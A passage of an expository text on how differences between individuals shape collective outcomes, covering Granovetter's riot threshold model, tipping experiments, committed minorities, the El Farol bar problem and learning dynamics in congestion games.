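In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, a few unusual agents could change the behavior of a whole population because the others responded to them. The same can happen when each person only decides whether to join a crowd. The main example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is a potential riot. Joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the chance of arrest falls. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the crowd that must have joined before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks.

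In the game version of the model, a person with threshold d gets a payoff of r − d for joining when a share r has already joined, and zero for staying out. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called instigators, riot even if nobody else does. The model also applies to going on strike, adopting new technologies and leaving a boring lecture.

Earlier theorists often reduced a crowd to a two-person game in which each member plays against all the others taken together. Granovetter objected that this works only if everyone has the same preferences.

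### Two crowds that differ by one person

There are 100 people in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An average-agent model, in which everyone waits for about 50 others, predicts no riot in either case. This is nearly right for the second crowd, but in the first everyone riots.

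Granovetter pointed out that newspaper reporters who saw only the outcome would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

### How spread alone can start a riot

Let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r. If a share r(t) has joined by time t, then everyone with a threshold up to r(t) joins next, so

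r(t+1) = F(r(t))

A crowd that starts from nobody grows until the share who have joined, r, reaches the lowest value at which r = F(r), where F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at most r. This is the simplest form of distribution model. It doesn't have to track which types have joined, because the joiners are always the people with the lowest thresholds.

Granovetter applied the equation to normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25%, counting negative thresholds as zero. The table gives the results for several standard deviations.

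| Standard deviation | Share who start unprompted | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 12.2 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 12.3 | 2.1% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 31% | 90% |

If everyone's threshold is exactly 25%, nobody starts. As thresholds spread out around 25%, the final share of people who join rises slowly to about 6%, then jumps to nearly everyone at a standard deviation of about 12.2 percentage points. The share declines at very wide spreads, because more people have thresholds above 100% and never join.

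Plotting F(r) against r, together with the diagonal F(r) = r, shows why the jump occurs. Where the curve is above the diagonal, more people are willing to join than have joined, so the crowd grows. With a standard deviation of 12, the curve starts at 1.9% and meets the diagonal at 4.0%, where the crowd stops growing. The curve is then below the diagonal until 8.6% and above it from there almost to 100%. The crossing at 8.6% is a tipping point, so if an outside event brought out 9% of the people, nearly everyone would follow.

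A wider spread means more people with very low thresholds, which raises the lower part of the curve. The two lower crossings move towards each other, meet at about 6.2% when the standard deviation is 12.2, and then disappear. Beyond that point, the crowd grows until almost everyone has joined, although the curve has moved by only a fraction of a percentage point.

The average-agent model, which gives everyone a threshold of 25%, is therefore a good approximation up to a standard deviation of 12.2 and a very bad one just above it. The error jumps at that point, rather than growing smoothly with the variance as one might expect from the Jensen formula, because each person who joins changes the situation that everyone else responds to.

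### Small crowds and the luck of the draw

The equation describes a large crowd, in which the actual thresholds closely match the distribution. At a standard deviation of 12.3, the curve is only about 0.12 percentage points above the diagonal at the narrowest point. In a crowd of 100, that gap is much less than one person, so the outcome depends on the thresholds of the particular people present.

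Granovetter considered a city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and every crowd is a random sample of 100 people. The distribution model predicts that everyone joins the riot. But 37% of these crouds contain no instigator (someone with a threshold of 0%), so no riot starts. Another 14% have one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so only one person riots.

The chance that everyone joins can also be calculated exactly. Everyone joins only if, for every number k from 0 to 99, more than k people have thresholds of k or less. Of the 100¹⁰⁰ ways to assign thresholds, 101⁹⁹ meet this condition, so a full riot occurs in 2.7% of crowds.

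Two cities with identical populations can therefore have very different histories. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering avoids one 90% of the time, and a city with ten gatherings avoids one 35% of the time. Seymour Spilerman found that the size of a city's Black population was the best predictor of the number and severity of its racial disorders in the 1960s. Granovetter suggested that larger populations might simply have had more gatherings, and so more chances for one to become a riot.

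In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated 100 crowds of 100 people at the critical point, drawing thresholds from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.2. Nearly everyone joined in about 25% of the crowds, and the riot failed in the rest. Crowds of 1,000 were no more predictable. Their participation averaged 26%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across crowds. At the critical point, even small random differences between finite crowds can decide the outcome.

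They then made individuals less predictable by having each person join with a probability that rose smoothly around their threshold, and by letting people who had joined leave again. On average, people acted against their threshold about 3% of the time. Outcomes became less random, with every crowd of 100 reaching full participation within 25 steps and every crowd of 1,000 within 10.

The distribution model explains this. A person who responds to the crowd with random error behaves, on average, like someone whose threshold is redrawn at every step. The error in these simulations has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Combined with the lasting spread in thresholds of 12.2, it gives a total of about 15, well above the critical value. Where the curve comes closest to the diagonal, it is now roughly four percentage points above it. Sampling error there is about one point with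 1,000 people, three with 100 and nine with 10. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, crowds of 10 did remain unpredictable.

The same errors can produce an instigator in crowds that are too uniform to start acting on their own. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this is one reason some revolutions surprise everyone. In all the distributions they tried, individual errors never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

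Their results also suggest when the distribution model is enough. Without individual errors, outcomes varied greatly between samples only in a narrow band of means and standard deviations. Outside that band, crowds of 100 mostly behaved as the equation predicts.

Small crowds can now be analyzed exactly as well as simulated. Fontanari's *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) solves the model for a crowd of any size with a single instigator. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) extends this to crowds where a fixed share of people join at the start, and derives how random variation blurs the jump as the crowd gets smaller.

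### Who sees whom

These formulas assume that everyone sees the whole crowd. Granovetter also considered people who give friends twice the weight of strangers. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people have joined, including 15 of their 20 friends there. The weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so this person joins, but they would not have joined if the others were all strangers.

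There are too many possible friendship patterns to list, and attempts to derive the distribution of outcomes analytically failed, so Granovetter and his co-workers generated random friendship networks by computer and simulated the crowd on each. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, friendships made little difference, and the riot rarely grew beyond five to ten people. In the crowd with every threshold from 0 to 99, the most common outcome for most settings was a single rioter instead of 100. A full riot in this crowd requires each person to react to the one before, so a single friendship in the wrong place can stop the riot from spreading.

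Social networks can also make people's thresholds differ. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* derives a broad distribution of thresholds from a model in which people become active through contact with active neighbours. An observer who measures thresholds as a share of the whole population could therefore mistake differences in people's contacts for differences in their preferences.

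### Norm change in the laboratory

Granovetter's paper contained no experiment. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020; journal version 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested a threshold model on 1,020 students in 54 groups, mostly of 20 people.

In every period, a computer paired the players at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over time, green became more profitable for more and more players, and eventually the whole group would have been better off with green. But players paid a penalty if their partner chose the other colour, and the penalty was larger when more of the group was choosing the partner's colour, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

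In the model, player i moves to green once a share

fᵢ = ½ − ½(1 + γᵢ) · b/p

has done so. Here b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour, p is the maximum penalty, and γᵢ is the number of rounds by which the player expects their own move to speed up the change. Someone who expects to have no effect has γᵢ = 0 and a threshold of ½ − ½ b/p, which Andreoni and colleagues call the tipping threshold. Once the group passes it, even these players want to switch.

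| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from the preferred colour | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
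| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions, with a sharp drop in the chance of change at a tipping threshold of about 35%. The formula explains why the drop is so sharp. If γ has a mean and standard deviation of 1, as in one of Andreoni and colleagues' main calculations, players' thresholds have mean ½ − b/p and standard deviation ½ b/p. When b/p is one quarter, these are 25% and 12.5%, just past the critical point in Granovetter's example. The tipping threshold at that ratio is 37.5%. A smaller b/p raises the mean and narrows the spread, and both make change less likely.

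The experiment is good evidence for thresholds but weak evidence about the effect of their spread, because it changed the mean and the spread together. The mean alone is enough to predict the results of the first three conditions. With the fitted average γ of 1.73, the average player's threshold is about 31% in the baseline and below zero in the next two, so an average-agent model would also predict no change in the baseline and change in the other two.

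The conditions that kept the tipping threshold at 43% changed what players expected of one another, and the poll worked best. Rewarding leaders produced early movers in every group, but only half the groups changed. Andreoni and colleagues point out that such rewards neglect people who are slightly less willing to move, whom a cascade also needs. The instigator in Granovetter's second crowd failed because it had no such people.

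### Committed minorities

Some people stick to a new convention whatever others do. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) surveys earlier experiments and simulations and reports that a committed minority of 20–30% is typically enough to change a social convention, though the figure depends on who interacts with whom and how much people remember.

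The effect of a committed minority depends on the game. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, simulated 10,000 agents who copied one another more often when the payoff difference was larger, along with zealots who always cooperated. In a stag hunt, where cooperating pays if enough others do it, cooperation among the ordinary agents jumped from almost none to complete when zealots made up about 15% of the population. In a prisoner's dilemma, the zealots had little effect. In a hawk-dove game, they slightly reduced cooperation because the other agents learned to exploit them.

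The critical number of zealots also fell when agents responded less precisely to payoffs. In the equations for an infinite population playing a stag hunt, reducing the sensitivity to payoffs from 10 to 1 lowered this number from about 40 per 100 ordinary agents to about 8. A critical percentage measured in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to other settings.

### Whom an intervention should target

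Campaigners against a harmful tradition try to get a minority to abandon it and hope that others will follow. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) studied this in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, with female genital cutting as the main case. Families in their model want to do what most others do, partly because conforming affects whom their children can marry, but they value cutting itself differently, so each family has its own threshold for abandoning it.

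If all families had the same threshold, persuading slightly more than that share of them to abandon cutting would lead the rest to follow. When thresholds differ, the share abandoning cutting follows Granovetter's equation, and there may be no tipping point, even though every family would follow a large enough majority.

Suppose a campaign persuades a fifth of all families to abandon cutting unconditionally, so that their thresholds fall to zero. It could choose the most amenable families, a random sample or the most resistant. The new curve is then

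- the larger of 0.2 and F(q) for amenable families,
- 0.2 + 0.8F(q) for a random sample,
- 0.2 + F(q), up to a maximum of 1, for resistant families,

where q is the share that has abandoned cutting. If thresholds have a mean of 47% and a standard deviation of 14%, the population ends up at 20% in the first case, 24% in the second and almost 100% in the third. Persuading amenable families uses up the people who would have been the first to follow others. Efferson and colleagues proved that, when everyone the campaign targets responds, a random target is never worse than an amenable one for spillovers, and a resistant target is never worse than a random one. Campaigns against cutting have traditionally worked with the people most open to change.

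The argument for targeting resistant families depends on being able to persuade them. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. If a family's chance of responding is 1 minus its threshold, the same campaign persuades about 15% of all families when it targets amenable ones, 11% when it targets a random sample and 7% when it targets resistant ones. None of the three leads to a cascade.

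Efferson and colleagues simulated 200 populations for each setting, using 121 threshold distributions and campaigns that reached 10% to 50% of people. The initial distribution mattered most. When most families had low thresholds, many others followed the people the campaign targeted, but when most had high thresholds, almost nobody did. The choice of target mattered only when the distribution was close to symmetric, and even then it mattered much less if resistant people seldom responded.

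In networks where people mainly knew others with similar thresholds, targeting resistant people lost its advantage, and targeting a random sample usually worked best because it placed some converts in every part of the network. This clustering could help a small campaign by giving it a foothold in one part of the population, but strong clustering generally stopped the change from spreading. Random networks did little to hinder the spread unless people had hardly any contacts, so the clustering of similar people was a bigger problem than the lack of contact with everyone.

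Group identity was a larger obstacle. If people sometimes chose the opposite of what another group did, the two groups could settle on different traditions, and one would keep cutting to be distinct. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable* bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment around the 2020 US election, which tested how tipping interventions work when people already have group identities.

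### Zero-sum norms and dependence on history

People may also differ in how they perceive the game. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, ask why some societies keep seeing one person's gain as another's loss when this belief makes them poorer. In their model, each agent has its own version of a two-action game, and versions that lead to higher earnings spread through the population. Agents choose actions by the logit rule and have lasting differences in precision and attitude to risk.

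Mengesha and colleagues first used a mean-field approximation. For each possible game, they averaged the probability of cooperating over the whole distribution of precision and risk attitudes, computed the game's expected payoff against the population, and followed the direction that raised this payoff. This method avoids the basic mistake of an average-agent model because it averages responses, not parameters. Risk-neutral populations ended up in coordination games. Risk-averse populations ended up in games where everyone defects, including the prisoner's dilemma. When risk-averse populations also weighed losses more heavily than equal gains, they returned to games that reward cooperation.

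They then simulated 200 agents for 200 periods, ten times, adding a network in which people tended to keep contacts with similar incomes. The simulation supported the end states from the mean-field calculation, but outcomes were more dispersed and depended on earlier events in the run. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the equations can identify stable norms but can't predict which one a particular population will reach, given its history and network.

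In Granovetter's model, an equation for a large population shows that the outcome can depend on history. A crowd whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 12 ends with 4% or nearly 100% of people participating, depending on whether something has pushed participation past 8.6%. The equation doesn't give the probability that chance events will push it that far. Simulation can estimate that probability, but ten runs are few for the purpose, because they have a 35% chance of missing an outcome that occurs one time in ten.

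The simulation also differs from the equations in several other ways, including its network, its small population and how agents learn, so the extra dependence on history can't be attributed to differences between agents alone. Mengesha and colleagues did compare simulations with the same average precision and risk attitude, and variation in these traits lowered total payoffs. In their sensitivity analysis, the parameter for normalising payoffs influenced wealth and inequality far more than precision or risk attitude did. The result that norms follow from attitudes to risk may therefore depend on how the model scales its payoffs.

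## Learners choosing between crowded options

Each extra person in a bar or on a road makes it worse for the others, whereas each person who joins a riot makes joining safer for everyone else. The best-known example of crowding is the El Farol problem, which Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, named after a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Every week, 100 people who can't consult one another decide whether to go, knowing only how many came in earlier weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stay at home.

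### Why a shared forecast fails

When everyone shares the same attendance forecast, their response to it makes it wrong. If all 100 people expect an attendance of 35, they all go, and if they all expect 80, nobody goes. An average-agent model has this problem because it gives everyone the typical person's rule. If that rule is to expect last week's attendance, then after a week with 35 people, 100 come, then none, and attendance keeps alternating between 100 and zero.

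Arthur instead gave people different forecasting rules. One rule predicts the same attendance as last week, another the same as two weeks ago, another the same as five weeks ago, and another 100 minus last week's attendance. If the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, these rules predict 35, 22, 76 and 65. People using the first two rules go, and people using the other two stay at home.

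Arthur made many copies of several dozen such rules and gave each of the 100 agents a random set of, for example, 6, 12 or 23. Each agent tracks how accurate its rules have been and acts on the one that is currently most accurate. Agents never get new rules, and nothing is random after the rules are handed out.

Average attendance in these simulations converged to 60, although the weekly numbers kept swinging. No cycle lasted, because if several people noticed that the bar was full every third week, they stayed home that week and the pattern disappeared. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, but the rules in use kept changing.

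Arthur explained the average by supposing that, for a long time, 70% of the rules in use predicted more than 60. Only about 30 people would come, so rules that predicted about 30 would become the most accurate, and more people would start going. The argument works only if the rules cover a reasonable range, because if every rule always predicted fewer than 60, everyone would go every week.

### The average and the swings around it

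Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, ran Arthur's original code for 10,000 weeks. Mean attendance was 59.07, the median was exactly 60 and the standard deviation was 12.8. Attendance crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 for a random sequence, so crowded and uncrowded weeks tended to alternate.

Zambrano also explained the median attendance with game theory. Arthur's agents judge a rule by its absolute error, and the median is the constant forecast with the smallest average absolute error. If median attendance were well above 60, the best forecasts would also be above 60, so agents would stay at home and the median would fall; the reverse would happen if it were well below 60. Zambrano proved that in a game where each player tries to predict attendance, every equilibrium has a median of 60 and a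 mean within one of it.

In equilibrium, players randomise independently, and 100 independent choices with a mean of 60 have a standard deviation of at most 4.9. The standard deviation in the simulation is more than twice that, because people with similar rules make the same mistake in the same week. A model in which everyone goes with probability 60% therefore gets average attendance right but greatly understates how often the bar is packed or nearly empty.

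Arthur expected that cleverer forecasters would make no qualitative difference. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, tested this by letting the forecasting rules evolve. Each of their 100 agents had ten equations that predicted attendance from up to ten past weeks. Before every decision, an agent made slightly altered copies of its equations, kept the ten with the smallest errors over the past 12 weeks, and repeated this ten times. In 300 runs of 982 weeks, attendance averaged 56.3 after the first 100 weeks. A typical run had a standard deviation of 17.6, and no run settled near 60.

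Fogel and colleagues attribute the difference to the random variation in their model, which Arthur's lacked. Another possible reason is that their agents all fitted the same kind of equation to the same 12 weeks, which would make their forecasts more alike. Either way, the average depends partly on how people learn, although it was roughly 60 in both simulations.

Fogel and colleagues also tabulated how often attendance went from any given figure to any other. They used only this table to predict the long-run distribution of attendance, and 300 new runs matched the prediction. A model with one variable therefore reproduced the aggregate behaviour of 100 agents with ten evolving equations each. It could not have replaced the simulation, because the numbers in the table came from simulated runs.

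The same contrast between average and individual behaviour seems to hold for people. Zambrano reports a 2002 experiment by Leady in which human subjects played the bar game. Average attendance was about 60%, but the subjects' choices did not approach any equilibrium.

### An equation for a thousand Q-learners

Arthur's agents forecast what others will do. Many learning algorithms do without forecasts and only keep track of how well each action has paid. One of the most common is Q-learning, in which an agent stores an estimate Qⱼ of the payoff from each action j. After taking action j and receiving a payoff r, it updates that estimate to

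(1 − α)Qⱼ + αr

and leaves the others unchanged. Here α is the learning rate. With α = 0.05, each new payoff counts for 5% of the estimate and the old estimate for 95%. In the version that Hu and colleagues studied, agents then choose by the logit rule, with the estimates in place of payoffs.

An agent that takes action j with probability xⱼ updates Qⱼ only that often, so on average

dQⱼ/dt = αxⱼ(rⱼ − Qⱼ)

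Hu and colleagues put this velocity into the continuity equation, which describes how the density of agents moves through the space of possible estimates. They compared the resulting average behaviour with 100 simulations of 1,000 agents in three games, using Q-learning and two other learning methods.

In the bar game, staying at home pays 0, and going pays 1 if fewer than 60% of the population go and −1 otherwise. In both the equation and the simulations, the average probability of going settled at about 60%. A harder version of the game lowered the threshold to 20% partway through the run and later raised it to 50%. The equation still followed the simulations well for all three learning methods.

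In a public goods game, defecting always earned 0.5 more than cooperating, yet the Q-learners ended up defecting only about 70% of the time. The logit rule explains this, because a logit player with their precision of 2 chooses an action that earns 0.5 more 73% of the time.

The last game was a choice between Mac and Windows computers, each of which becomes more useful as more people buy it. If a share x of the population uses Macs, the payoff from a Mac is 3x − 1 higher than the payoff from Windows, so Macs are better once more than a third of the population has them. When about 28% started with Macs, the Q-learners moved to Macs, while the other two kinds of learner all moved to Windows. At a precision of 2, a logit equilibrium must satisfy x = q(2(3x − 1)), where q is the logit curve. The only solution is about 98%, so even when the starting share is below a third, the Q-learners' mistakes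 raise it above that threshold.

Hu and colleagues compared only the average probability of each action, so their results are good evidence that the equation predicts the mean but weaker evidence that it predicts the whole distribution.

### Spread in strategies slows the average

Cross learning, one of the other learning methods, shows how the spread of a population affects its average. When an agent takes an action and receives a payoff r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it moves its probability of taking that action a fraction r of the way to 1. If two actions have payoffs r₁ and r₂, the agent's probability x of taking action 1 changes on average at the rate x(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂), which is the replicator equation for a single agent.

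From this, Hu and colleagues derived the movement of the population's mean. If the probabilities have mean m and variance v, their result becomes

dm/dt = (r₁ − r₂)(m(1 − m) − v)

An average-agent model leaves out v, so it always predicts learning that is too fast. If everyone has x = 0.5, the second factor is 0.25. If half the agents have x = 0.1 and half have x = 0.9, it is 0.09, and the mean moves 36% as fast. If half have x = 0 and half have x = 1, nobody learns, because a Cross learner that has stopped trying an action never tries it again.

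Because these agents differ only in what they have learned so far, Hu and colleagues warn against applying their equation to heterogeneous populations.

### Two roads and many kinds of driver

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, using a congestion game inspired by the El Farol problem. Drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. If Q is the total traffic and x̄ is the share of all drivers on road 1, the travel times are (1 − b)Qx̄ on road 1 and bQ(1 − x̄) on road 2, which are equal when x̄ = b. With b = 0.3, the same amount of traffic slows road 1 more than road 2, and road 1 carries 30% of the traffic in equilibrium.

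The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm in machine learning. Each driver keeps a weight for each road and picks a road with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the driver learns the costs of both roads, including the one not taken. The driver then multiplies each weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's cost, so the slower road loses more weight.

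Drivers come in types, which differ in learning rate and in their starting probabilities. If type i takes road 1 with probability xᵢ, its probability in the next round is

xᵢ / (xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) · exp(aᵢ(x̄ − b)))

Type i's learning rate, scaled by the amount of traffic Q, is aᵢ = Q · ln(1/(1 − εᵢ)). In each round, the type's log odds of taking road 1, ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)), fall by aᵢ(x̄ − b). All types respond to the same excess traffic, x̄ − b, but faster learners respond more.

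Bielawski and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, learning rates of 1 and 3, and b = 0.3, which means both roads are equally slow when 30% of drivers take road 1. The slow group starts with 20% of its drivers on road 1 and the fast group with 60%, for an average of 40%. Road 1 therefore has 10 percentage points too much traffic, and the log odds of choosing it fall by 0.1 in the slow group and 0.3 in the fast group. The shares become 18.4% and 52.6%, and the average falls to 35.5%. Further rounds bring the groups to 16.7% and 43.3%, which average 30%.

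### Many equilibria and one running total

If all drivers are identical, the only equilibrium that uses both roads has each driver taking road 1 with probability b. If there are several types of driver, any combination of probabilities whose weighted average is b is an equilibrium, because both roads are then equally slow and no driver gains by switching. For example, if b = 0.3 and there are two equal groups, both groups could take road 1 with probability 30%, or one could take it with probability 10% and the other with probability 50%.

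The starting composition determines which equilibrium the population can reach. If both groups in the example above start at 40%, the average still starts at 40%, but the slow group now ends at 34.7% and the fast group at 25.3%. An average-agent model correctly predicts the traffic on each road in both cases, but it can't predict which drivers will use each road.

Bielawski and colleagues found that the whole population, however many types it has, follows a single equation. Let S be the running total of x̄ − b over all rounds so far. Each type's log odds are its starting log odds minus aᵢS, so S determines what every type does, and

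next S = S + x̄(S) − b

The equation is exact. Differences between drivers enter through x̄(S), which averages over all the types, so a simulation of 999 types has to update only one number, S, per round. S is not the aggregate strategy, however, and two populations with the same share on road 1 can evolve differently if their starting compositions differ.

The equation also shows when the population settles down. A small disturbance to S changes by a factor of

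1 − average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

in every round, where the xᵢ are the equilibrium shares. It dies out if the average is less than 2. Since x(1 − x) can't exceed one quarter, the average is always less than 2 if every learning rate is below 8. In the preprint of their paper, Bielawski and colleagues prove that such a population converges from any starting point.

Above 8, the result depends on how the types are arranged. In the table, b is 0.3, the two groups are equally large, and the average learning rate is always 10.

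| Rate of group 1 | Rate of group 2 | Group 1 on road 1 | Group 2 on road 1 | Average of ax(1 − x) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30% | 30% | 2.10 | Unstable |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 1.70 | Stable |
| 16 | 4 | 10% | 50% | 1.22 | Stable |
| 4 | 16 | 10% | 50% | 2.18 | Unstable |

An average-agent model has a learning rate of 10 and a share of 30%, so it predicts an unstable equilibrium in all four cases. When the learning rates are equal, variance in the shares makes the equilibrium more stable, because drivers with a strong habit change their behaviour little after a bad day. When the rates differ, fast learners can destabilise the whole population if they are nearly undecided, but they do little harm if they have a strong habit.

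### Chaos with a predictable average

Learners overshoot when they react too strongly to yesterday's traffic. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for identical drivers choosing between two roads, the equilibrium becomes unstable when the learning rate a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), where b is the equilibrium share of drivers on road 1. That threshold is 8 if the roads are equally good and about 9.5 if b is 0.3. With equally good roads and a learning rate of 10, the share on road 1 ends up alternating between 14.5% and 85.5%, because each day most drivers on the crowded road switch to the other one.

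More traffic has the same effect as faster learning because it increases the differences in delay between roads. On two equally good roads, drivers with ε = 0.1 have an effective learning rate of 8 when total traffic is about 76 units. Above that they start to oscillate, although each driver still responds in the same way to a given delay. A larger population therefore removes finite-size noise but can make the equilibrium unstable.

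Simultaneous updates cause the overshooting. If drivers adjusted continuously, S would move smoothly to its resting point, whatever their learning rates. A continuous-time equation for this game, with or without types, therefore predicts convergence in cases where the round-by-round model never settles.

When every type learns very fast, a positive S puts nearly everyone on road 2, and S falls by b. A negative S puts nearly everyone on road 1, and S rises by 1 − b. If b is one half, the steps up and down are equal and can alternate. If b is 0.3, S rises by 0.7 and falls by 0.3, so a two-day cycle can't balance. Bielawski and colleagues proved that for any b other than one half, a population in which all types learn fast enough has a cycle that repeats every three days. By a 1975 theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, this implies cycles of every length. It also implies chaos, meaning that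 there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and separate again infinitely often.

This definition doesn't guarantee chaotic behaviour from a typical starting point, since the starting points that produce it could be rare. In simulations with 999 types of driver, whose learning rates ranged from 6 to 42, the drivers' behaviour was still changing erratically from round to round after 20,000 rounds.

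Even then, the average traffic over time converges to the equilibrium. S is the running total of x̄ − b. When S is large and positive, nearly everyone is on road 2 and S falls, and when it is large and negative it rises, so S stays within fixed bounds. The average of x̄ − b over T rounds is S/T, which therefore shrinks to zero as T grows. This holds for any mix of learning rates and starting beliefs, so the average cost of each road over time is the same as in equilibrium, Qb(1 − b).

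Drivers do worse in the cycle between 14.5% and 85.5% than in equilibrium, because each road is slowest on the days when most drivers are on it. Each road's travel time averages out to its equilibrium value, but the average driver's trip takes 50% longer than in equilibrium. In general, the extra travel time as a fraction of the equilibrium travel time is the average of (x̄ − b)² divided by b(1 − b). Bielawski and colleagues found that average travel time can be lower when the population behaves chaotically than when it follows a regular cycle, though it is always above the equilibrium level.

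The averages for individual types also differ from their equilibrium values. In the two-group example, Bielawski and colleagues multiplied both learning rates by a common factor. As they increased the factor, the average traffic on road 1 stayed at 30%, but each group's average moved away from its equilibrium value and changed irregularly.

Bielawski and colleagues present their theorem as a mathematical version of Arthur's finding that attendance never settles but averages 60, although the theorem applies to a different learning rule. A driver using multiplicative weights effectively remembers the total of all past costs, which pulls the average back to b. Fogel and colleagues' agents chose their equations using only the past 12 weeks, which may be why their average attendance stayed below 60.

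### When designers choose the learning rates

Bielawski and colleagues take the learning rates as given. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) asked what rates people would choose for software that picks their routes. They simulated 100 Q-learners in a road network based on the Braess paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey longer.

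The network has an upper route, a lower route and a crossing route that uses the congestible part of each. Let u, d and c be the shares of drivers on the three routes. The upper route takes 1 + u + c, the lower route takes 1 + d + c, and the crossing takes u + d + 2c, which equals 1 + c because the shares sum to 1. The crossing is never slower than the others, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the journey time is 2. If half the drivers took the upper route and half the lower, the journey time would be 1.5.

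Each agent took the route with the best estimate 99% of the time and a random route 1% of the time. Under many settings the population never settled. Average journey times dropped suddenly from near 2 and then crept back up as agents returned to the crossing. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to Q-learners updating their estimates only for the routes they take. Their estimates for the other routes are out of date, so many agents can react to conditions that no longer hold.

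In Bielawski and colleagues' two-road model, instability makes journeys longer because the equilibrium is the best outcome. In the Braess network, the equilibrium has the longest possible average journey time, 2, so departures from it can only shorten journeys or make no difference. Journeys were shortest when all agents had a learning rate between about 0.6 and 0.8, and generally longer when everyone learned slowly.

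Those rates would not last if each agent's rate were chosen separately. If everyone else has a rate of 0.6, a single agent does best with a rate of about 0.01, because fast learners make journey times noisy and a slow learner averages out the noise. If everyone else learns very slowly, a single agent does best with a high rate, which lets it follow the slow cycles. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that no common learning rate is an equilibrium, because an agent can always gain by having a different one, and that designers would end up with a mixture of high and low rates. They did not work out which mixture, so the journey times it would produce are unknown.

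They also drew the other agents' rates from uniform distributions with a mean of 0.5, from no spread to the full range from 0 to 1. The best rate for a single agent stayed the same, but the range of rates that gave it a clear advantage narrowed. A designer using an average-agent model would therefore get roughly the right advice in this game. However, the test measured only the single agent's advantage. It did not measure whether the spread changed journey times for the whole population, the way the spread of learning rates changed the outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

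Carissimo and colleagues let agents learn the journey times of routes they had not taken. Each agent gained by using this information, but when all of them used it quickly, the cycles disappeared and the population stayed near the slow equilibrium. They suggest that a traffic authority unable to set the learning rates could shorten journeys by delaying the information.

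## Populations whose differences average out

An average can sometimes describe a population accurately even when its players differ. In the example of two roads with many kinds of driver, average traffic over time is the same for any mix of learning rates. One equation can also describe players with different preferences if they all revise their strategies equally often. Other populations come close to some kind of average, for reasons that vary.

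### Players who ask whether their payoff is good enough

Some players never look at what others earn. They repeat an action if their own payoff was good enough and try something else if it wasn't. Bumblebees forage roughly like this, staying on a plant if the last flower held enough nectar and leaving if it didn't.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*, studied a population of such players. Each plays a game with two actions, A and B, in groups of d players, and compares its average payoff π with an aspiration e. It then switches to the other action with probability

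g(β(e − π))

where g is an increasing function. The selection intensity β sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 players switch at a constant rate whatever they earn, and at very high β they switch whenever they fall short of their aspiration. Everyone has the same aspiration, but players differ in g and keep the same g for life. If g(u) is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), a player who exactly meets the aspiration switches half the time. If it is 1/(1 + 10e^(−u)), the player switches one time in eleven.

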